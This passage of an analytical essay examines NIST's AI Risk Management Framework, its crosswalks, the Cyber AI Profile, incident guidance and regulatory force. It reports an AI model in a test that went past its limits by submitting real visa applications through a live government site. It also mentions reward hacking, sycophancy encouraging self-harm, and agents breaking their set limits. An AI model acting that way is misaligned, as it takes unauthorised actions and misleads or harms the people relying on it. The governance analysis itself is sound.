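- A company with several AI systems can score each one and combine the results, or score itself as a whole.

The invented employer might have an excellent log for its hiring tool and none for the chatbot on its website. Separate scores would show this difference, which a Profile or a single company-wide score could obscure.

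Because the model is flexible, two companies can choose different levels of detail, so their totals are not easy to compare, even though comparison was one reason for building on a widely known framework. There is also little evidence so far that the model works. Dotan and colleagues tested it in consultations and dry runs with a convenience sample of start-up leaders, investors and AI ethics experts, and left case studies for later. They have shown that the AI RMF can be turned into a scoring system, but it is not yet known whether higher scores go with fewer or less serious incidents.

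### Crosswalks and their limits

A crosswalk matches the items of one framework with those of another framework, standard or law. It can save work. For example, an employer that already documents bias tests for one set of rules can use a crosswalk to find where the same records might be useful for another.

NIST published a crosswalk to accompany the AI RMF, and Dhiman notes that NIST has also produced crosswalks to international standards. The CSF has a larger system for this purpose, which developed from the informative references in the 2014 Core. NIST's *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026) announced a guide to the system in August. The guide covers direct downloads, an online reference tool and a programme for sharing references.

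The rows below come from three mappings. One is a sample from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a slide presentation on a CSF profile for AI. Another is from the Dotan questionnaire, and the third is from Dhiman's comparison of the AI RMF with the European Union's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in organisations.

| Item | Matched with | Source |
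|---|---|---|
| CSF 2.0, PR.AA-01: the organisation manages identities and credentials | 14 controls in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53 | NIST |
| AI RMF, Measure 2.11: the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results | "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues" | Dotan and colleagues |
| AI RMF, Govern function | ISO/IEC 42001 clauses on leadership and context, and duties of providers under the AI Act | Dhiman |

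In the first row, one outcome corresponds to 14 controls, so a company with only one of them in place cannot conclude that it has achieved the outcome. The second row is a close match, except that Dotan and colleagues added the word "regularly", so a company that tested its model once and filed the results could claim Measure 2.11 and still score badly on the statement. The third row links a whole function to some clauses of a standard and a set of legal duties. It can help someone find the relevant text, but it's too broad to count as evidence of compliance.

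A match in a crosswalk records somebody's judgement that two texts overlap. It does not show how much they overlap, or whether an organisation has done what either text describes. A match may also hold in only one direction, when a narrow requirement falls inside a broad one.

Dhiman argues that better wording cannot remove some of the differences between the three documents, because they have different legal force, govern different things and mean different things by risk. All three affect the hiring tool. Employment is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so whether the tool counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Under the AI RMF, the employer assesses the risk in context and may find it large or small. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the employer's management system, which an accredited body can certify without deciding whether the tool is acceptable.

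The employer could therefore hold a valid ISO certificate, have an AI RMF Profile with no remaining gaps, and still break the AI Act. It has some time to prepare, because the EU agreed in May 2026 to delay the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. A crosswalk of clause numbers could stay accurate through such a change and still mislead a company about its current duties.

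Sometimes a law gives a voluntary framework legal weight. Colorado's original AI Act recognised the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced the act in 2026. A company that had relied on that defence would have had to check its legal position again, although neither framework had changed.

Dhiman proposes keeping one library of controls and one body of evidence, organised in eight areas of governance, while recording a separate conclusion about risk under each of the three documents. This seems sensible, since the employer could reuse its bias tests without assuming that a conclusion under one document holds under the others. Dhiman illustrates the method with a medical tool and a credit-scoring system but has not tested it in the field, and he assumes a large organisation that relies on cloud computing.

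### Bringing AI into the CSF

NIST is also extending the CSF to AI directly. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), published in December as preliminary draft IR 8596, is a Community Profile built on the CSF 2.0 Core. NIST is separately preparing control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of safeguards to AI systems.

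The draft has three subjects. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems and whatever they rely on, including models, prompts and training data. "Defend" covers using AI in security work, such as sorting alerts. "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI themselves, for instance to write convincing malicious emails. The hiring tool would come under Secure, but only for cybersecurity, because Megas and colleagues place everything else outside the profile's scope. The misread CVs in the earlier example involved no attacker, so the employer would still need the AI RMF for them.

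The draft goes further than the AI RMF by proposing a priority for every CSF subcategory under each of the three subjects. It has been difficult to agree on what the priorities mean. The April 2026 slides give managing identities and credentials priority 1 under Thwart, with the advice that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". The priority and the advice are compatible, because AI makes stolen credentials a more urgent problem without changing the remedy. But a reader looking for what is new about AI could easily take the high priority to mean that new practices are needed.

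Commenters asked NIST to clarify its definitions and method, and it presented four options:

- keep the three levels and define them better
- use four levels, including one for work to do first
- rate how far the AI-specific considerations differ from traditional cybersecurity
- drop the priorities altogether

The third option would address a different question from the first two, since a familiar task can be urgent and a new one can wait. NIST has met resistance to ranking elsewhere too. It dropped the earlier draft's "criticality tables" from its revised semiconductor profile, one of several changes it made in response to feedback. These cases suggest that organisations agree more easily on a list of outcomes than on their order, which would help explain why NIST leaves ranking to AI RMF users.

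The comment period on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026. NIST discussed the text at a workshop that month and at three online sessions in April and May. By mid-November, the project's page had been renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, following the agency's change of terminology, and listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". Under its roadmap, NIST still plans to release an initial public draft, hold another workshop and possibly release a second draft before the final version.

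A broader draft covers how to manage technology risk across an enterprise. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced the first revision of Special Publication (SP) 800-221 on 22 October, with comments due by 7 December. It lists "super intelligence" as a source of technology risk, alongside cybersecurity, privacy, supply chains, industrial equipment and connected devices. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, links managing these risks to the six functions of CSF 2.0 and makes Govern central.

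The main tool is the risk register, a running list of risks. Each part of an enterprise keeps one, and the entries feed into a single profile for senior leaders. NIST wants organisations to express the risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that leaders can compare, for example, an AI risk with the risk of an unreliable supplier.

That would bring the hiring tool into the employer's ordinary budget decisions. The people making those decisions might never see a separate spreadsheet kept by an AI team. But this approach has the same weakness as NIST's business case for privacy. The 140 applicants bear most of the harm from the misread CVs, so the incident could rank near the bottom of the register unless the employer had already made fair treatment of applicants part of its mission.

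## Whether a cybersecurity model suits AI risk

The practical argument for reusing the CSF's design is that companies already know it and can add AI to the work they organise around it. In version 1.0 of the AI framework, NIST advised against considering AI risks in isolation and expected organisations to save effort by treating them alongside cybersecurity and privacy risks. Some of these risks overlap, since the theft of training data is a data breach and the software around a model needs patching like any other.

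In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) argued that a cybersecurity model suits AI risk, at least for the most capable general-purpose models. They first considered nuclear power, which relies on "defence in depth", the use of several independent safeguards so that no single failure is disastrous. They liked the principle but doubted that the nuclear industry's methods would transfer to AI, because reactors come in a few well-understood designs and their accidents tend to follow a standard course, whereas AI systems vary much more and can fail in many ways.

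Cybersecurity seemed a closer match for AI because its systems and threats also keep changing. Cloud computing and remote work had forced defenders to stop relying on a guarded network perimeter, and researchers were disclosing about 20,000 new software vulnerabilities a year. AI had changed just as fast, going from the game-playing AlphaGo to large language models in seven years. Both fields also face people who deliberately look for weaknesses. In 2016, Twitter users took less than a day to get Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to produce highly offensive content.

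A list of known attacks soon goes out of date under these conditions. Broad functions last longer because clear responsibilities, limited access and good monitoring also help against new attacks. Ee and colleagues therefore advised developers to start with the AI RMF and later add one framework that follows the stages of development and another that catalogues attackers' methods.

The comparison with cybersecurity is weaker outside frontier AI. Determined adversaries matter much less when a hiring tool misreads CVs than when someone might use a model to make a biological weapon.

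### A trial on seven companies' promises

In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and colleagues matched the main commitments with AI RMF subcategories to see what was missing.

| Function | What the commitments covered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sharing information with other companies and the public | Risk management processes, staff authority and leaders' accountability (Govern 1 to 3) |
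| Map | Every category except Map 1 | Setting out the context, including risk tolerance |
| Measure | Every category except Measure 4 | Checking whether the measurements work |
| Manage | Very little | Acting on test results before release (Manage 1 and 2), and monitoring and incident response afterwards (Manage 4) |

The most useful finding was that the companies promised extensive testing but did not say that a bad result would delay or stop a release. Another commitment, to protect models from theft, had no good match in the AI RMF, and Ee and colleagues assigned it to the CSF. This supports using the two frameworks together.

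The matching was generous, because a category counted as covered if the commitments touched on any one of its subcategories. The commitments were also brief, and nobody had presented them as complete risk programmes. Even so, the AI RMF made it possible to identify precisely what work was missing. A comparison of texts cannot show whether the companies were already doing some of that work without having promised it.

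### Harm with no attacker

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an AI model filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department in 2026, during a test by Anthropic. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live website and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications and said that its systems were never compromised. There was no attacker and no breach, and nobody had told the model to submit the real form.

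NIST knew in 2023 that older guidance left gaps. In Appendix B of version 1.0, it lists ways AI differs from traditional software. For example, training data may not represent the setting where people use the system, and developers can find it hard to decide what to test. NIST then names five things that existing frameworks could not adequately do.

| Gap that NIST named | Example | Attacker needed? |
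|---|---|---|
| Managing harmful bias | A model scores applicants from one community too low | No |
| Confronting the risks of generative AI | A chatbot invents a court case | Not always |
| Fully addressing attacks on machine learning | Someone alters an image slightly so that a model misreads it | Yes |
| Accounting for AI's complex attack surface and the security abuses that AI enables | A criminal uses a model to write malicious software | Yes |
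| Considering third-party AI and models moved to new uses | A company adapts a model from one field to another and misses a new kind of error | No |

Two of the five gaps concern security itself, so NIST considered the older frameworks incomplete even in their own field. It has since begun developing a Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI.

In the same appendix, NIST wrote that the older frameworks share features with the AI RMF, including a focus on outcomes and, often, a Core of functions, categories and subcategories. This is consistent with the gaps it identified, because those gaps are in the frameworks' content, and a Core can include an outcome about fairness as easily as one about firewalls.

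Security methods can also help when there is no attacker. If Anthropic had blocked its test environment from reaching live government websites, the model could not have filed the applications, and restricting what a system can reach is ordinary security work. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) apply this reasoning to AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent breaks the limits set for it by taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. Their ten voluntary practices explicitly build on CSF 2.0 and fall into five stages (Prepare, Detect, Respond, Recover and Report). Detect, Respond and Recover are also the names of CSF functions.

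This is good evidence that the CSF helps contain an AI system that exceeds its instructions, but the CSF does little for the bank whose model gives unfair scores while staying within every limit.

### Incident guidance for misuse and malfunction

SP 800-61 is NIST's main guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes the guide's 2025 revision as a CSF Community Profile for incident response teams everywhere. Nelson presented the paper at NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, where the agency asked participants whether existing guidance was sufficient.

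The NIST slides for the workshop list malfunctions that would be unusual in a security manual. One is "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Another is sycophancy, which can include encouraging a user's delusions or self-harm. A security team can restore a damaged database from a backup, but it has no equivalent remedy for a person whom a chatbot has encouraged to hurt themselves. Recovery would have to include helping that person, which takes skills that network engineers rarely have.

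NIST planned one effort to update cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI and another to develop recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety. In November, NIST published the workshop report, IR 8621, which covers both kinds of incident. The report identifies future work, including updating SP 800-61, exploring new resources to help model developers prepare, and improving evidence collection.

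The boundary between the two parts is not always clear. Sean McGregor's workshop slides sort AI incidents into accidents, security incidents and misuse. He pointed out that misuse becomes a security incident if a hosted model was not supposed to serve the request. The same harmful answer could therefore be a security incident at a company that had forbidden it but misuse at one that had not, so a company with fewer rules might report fewer security incidents. The emphasis on public safety also makes it unclear how much attention NIST will give to less visible failures, such as unfair hiring scores.

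### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under the AI RMF, an organisation sets its own risk tolerance, although outsiders may bear the harm. NIST acknowledged that residual risk, the risk left after treatment, "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". It asks providers to document this risk so that users know about it. Documentation helps a customer who can choose another product, but a job applicant usually cannot choose the employer's software.

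The same problem exists in cybersecurity but is milder. A company that loses its customers' records also pays for repairs and may lose business, so it has some reason to prevent the loss. The Privacy Framework put more weight on harm to individuals, but it also let each organisation set its own risk tolerance.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) would give the decision to regulators. Before going ahead, developers of high-risk AI would have to show that they were keeping each type of risk below a limit set by the regulator. The paper's example limits include 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 10,000 for a widespread increase in discrimination. A developer could support its case with tests of the model's behaviour or evidence about the model's internal workings or training. The regulator could also look at information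 security, safety culture and emergency plans.

Wasil and colleagues credit NIST with providing a common language, but they argue that a voluntary framework that sets no risk tolerance should not replace binding rules. They strongly agree with the passage in version 1.0 that says that where catastrophic risks are present or severe harms are occurring, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can sufficiently manage the risks. NIST lets the organisation judge when it has reached that point, but Wasil and colleagues want a regulator to review the evidence.

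Even if NIST had been able to impose a risk limit, it could reasonably have argued against a single limit for everyone, because the acceptable level of risk depends on the use. A film recommender and a medical device, for example, should not face the same test. Wasil and colleagues avoid this difficulty by applying their proposal only to advanced, high-risk systems.

Their numbers are harder to defend, even as illustrations. In their nuclear power example, a reactor design must keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Their AI limits have no time period, so it is unclear whether "1 in 100,000" means per year, per model or per company. No one has a reliable way to show that an AI system meets such a limit, either.

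### What the Measure function can deliver

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, express a similar idea as an expected amount of harm:

R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

Here ω is a possible outcome, L(ω) is the harm it would cause and p(ω) is its probability. Suppose that over a year a system has a 2% chance of a fault causing 100 units of harm and a 0.1% chance of one causing 5,000. Then R = 0.02 × 100 + 0.001 × 5,000 = 7. If the serious fault is really ten times as likely, R rises to 52. The result depends heavily on the probability of a rare event, which developers are least able to check.

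NIST gave several reasons why such estimates are difficult. Laboratory results may not hold in real use. A developer and its customer may measure risk differently, and the developer may not disclose its method. Comparing a system with a human is also hard when the two do the task in different ways. Metrics can be too simple, and people can game them. NIST added that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high or low.

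Measure is nevertheless the largest function in the Core, and a Profile with every Measure row filled in could give a board more confidence than the tests justify. But the function does not require a number for everything. Measure 1.1 includes documenting the risks that an organisation cannot or will not measure. Guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, which Ee and colleagues recommend, similarly tells developers to track important risks that they cannot yet measure. Knowing that nobody could test a system for a particular failure helps the person deciding whether to release it.

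Banerjee and Raju make a different criticism, that the AI RMF and similar guides are organisational frameworks that do not infer risk from a system's observed behaviour. Their proposed model, CENTRY, would do this continually. It predicts how a deployed system will interact with its surroundings and compares the prediction with what happens. If the two differ, it estimates whether the data, the hardware or the model is the likely source, and it can then change how the system uses them.

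For the hiring tool in the earlier example, CENTRY might detect the sudden fall in scores for two-column CVs and trace it to the software update. However, it does not measure harm or its probability directly, and Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not identify the source of a risk. A surprising change may also be harmless, and CENTRY could miss a tool that had been unfair from its first day, because the unfair scores might match its predictions. A method like CENTRY could help with the monitoring that the AI RMF calls for, but people would still have to decide what counts as harm and look for it.

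### Outcomes without controls

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 cybersecurity controls, in 20 families, for organisations that need more direction than an outcome gives. Control AC-6, for example, limits users and programs to the access they need for their assigned tasks. A 2023 paper by Ee and colleagues found no comparable catalogue for the safety and security of frontier AI. The lack of one made it harder for developers to find suitable measures or check that they had enough, and harder for outsiders to compare developers. The paper asked NIST or an industry body to write one.

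NIST has begun work on part of this with control overlays that will adapt SP 800-53 to five uses of AI: language model assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists no full public draft of any overlay as of its October 2026 update.

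Even the finished overlays will cover only some of the AI RMF. They are meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, the traditional goals of information security. A bank may be able to use them to keep attackers away from its training data, but they are unlikely to help it choose a fairness test.

Federal agencies also struggle to put AI risk frameworks into practice. NIST researcher Martin Stanley discussed where they have difficulty in a January 2026 interview, summarised in GovCIO Media's *NIST Explains What’s Next for Federal AI Standards*.

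There are still good reasons to keep the outcomes separate from the controls. A long list of controls dates more quickly. It can also encourage staff to tick boxes, which is one reason Ee and colleagues themselves valued the focus on outcomes. The suggested actions in NIST's Playbook and Generative AI Profile also provide some of the missing detail. But the CSF could refer its users to established standards from the start, and the AI RMF had far fewer to draw on. NIST reused a structure that had worked partly because of the technical material behind it, and much of the equivalent material for AI does not yet exist.

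### The force of a voluntary framework

Shortly after the release of version 1.0, Dodson wrote in *NIST Issues New Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* that no law required AI developers to use a risk management framework, though a growing number of proposals would. NIST acknowledged that using the voluntary AI RMF alone will not provide the accountability, culture and incentives organisations need.

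Governments can later add incentives to follow a voluntary framework. In 2017 President Trump's Executive Order 13800 directed federal agencies to use the CSF, which made it compulsory for much of the government while it remained voluntary for companies. The AI RMF has had less secure support. President Biden's 2023 order on AI promoted it, but is no longer in force. Dhiman reports that several US agencies refer to the framework, and that it is increasingly an expected baseline among agencies and in procurement. A company that wants a government contract may therefore have to follow it in practice.

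Colorado's original AI law, since repealed and replaced, gave companies a strong incentive to adopt the AI RMF by recognising it as a basis for a legal defence. But the AI RMF has no minimum set of outcomes, so a judge applying such a law would have to decide how much of the framework a company must follow to qualify for the defence.

New duties may come through incident reporting instead. According to Hoefer, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include notifying the government, but they are voluntary.

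### Whether the frameworks reduce harm

A framework can be well designed and widely used without preventing much harm. Ee and colleagues compared commitments with a list of outcomes, while Wasil and colleagues and Banerjee and Raju proposed alternatives. None of them compared the incident records of organisations that had adopted the AI RMF with those of organisations that hadn't.

A fair comparison of companies that adopt the AI Risk Management Framework with companies that don't would be difficult. "Adoption" can mean following anything from a few subcategories to all 72. Careful companies may be the first to adopt the framework, in which case their better results might owe little to it. There is also a bias against adopters, because a company that follows Manage 4.3 tracks its errors and may appear to have more of them than a company that doesn't track them.

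Researchers studying the CSF can at least use the breach notices that state laws require. An unfair credit model triggers no such notice, and the people it rejects may never learn why. Mandatory reporting of AI incidents would give researchers better records, but only of the incidents that developers notice.
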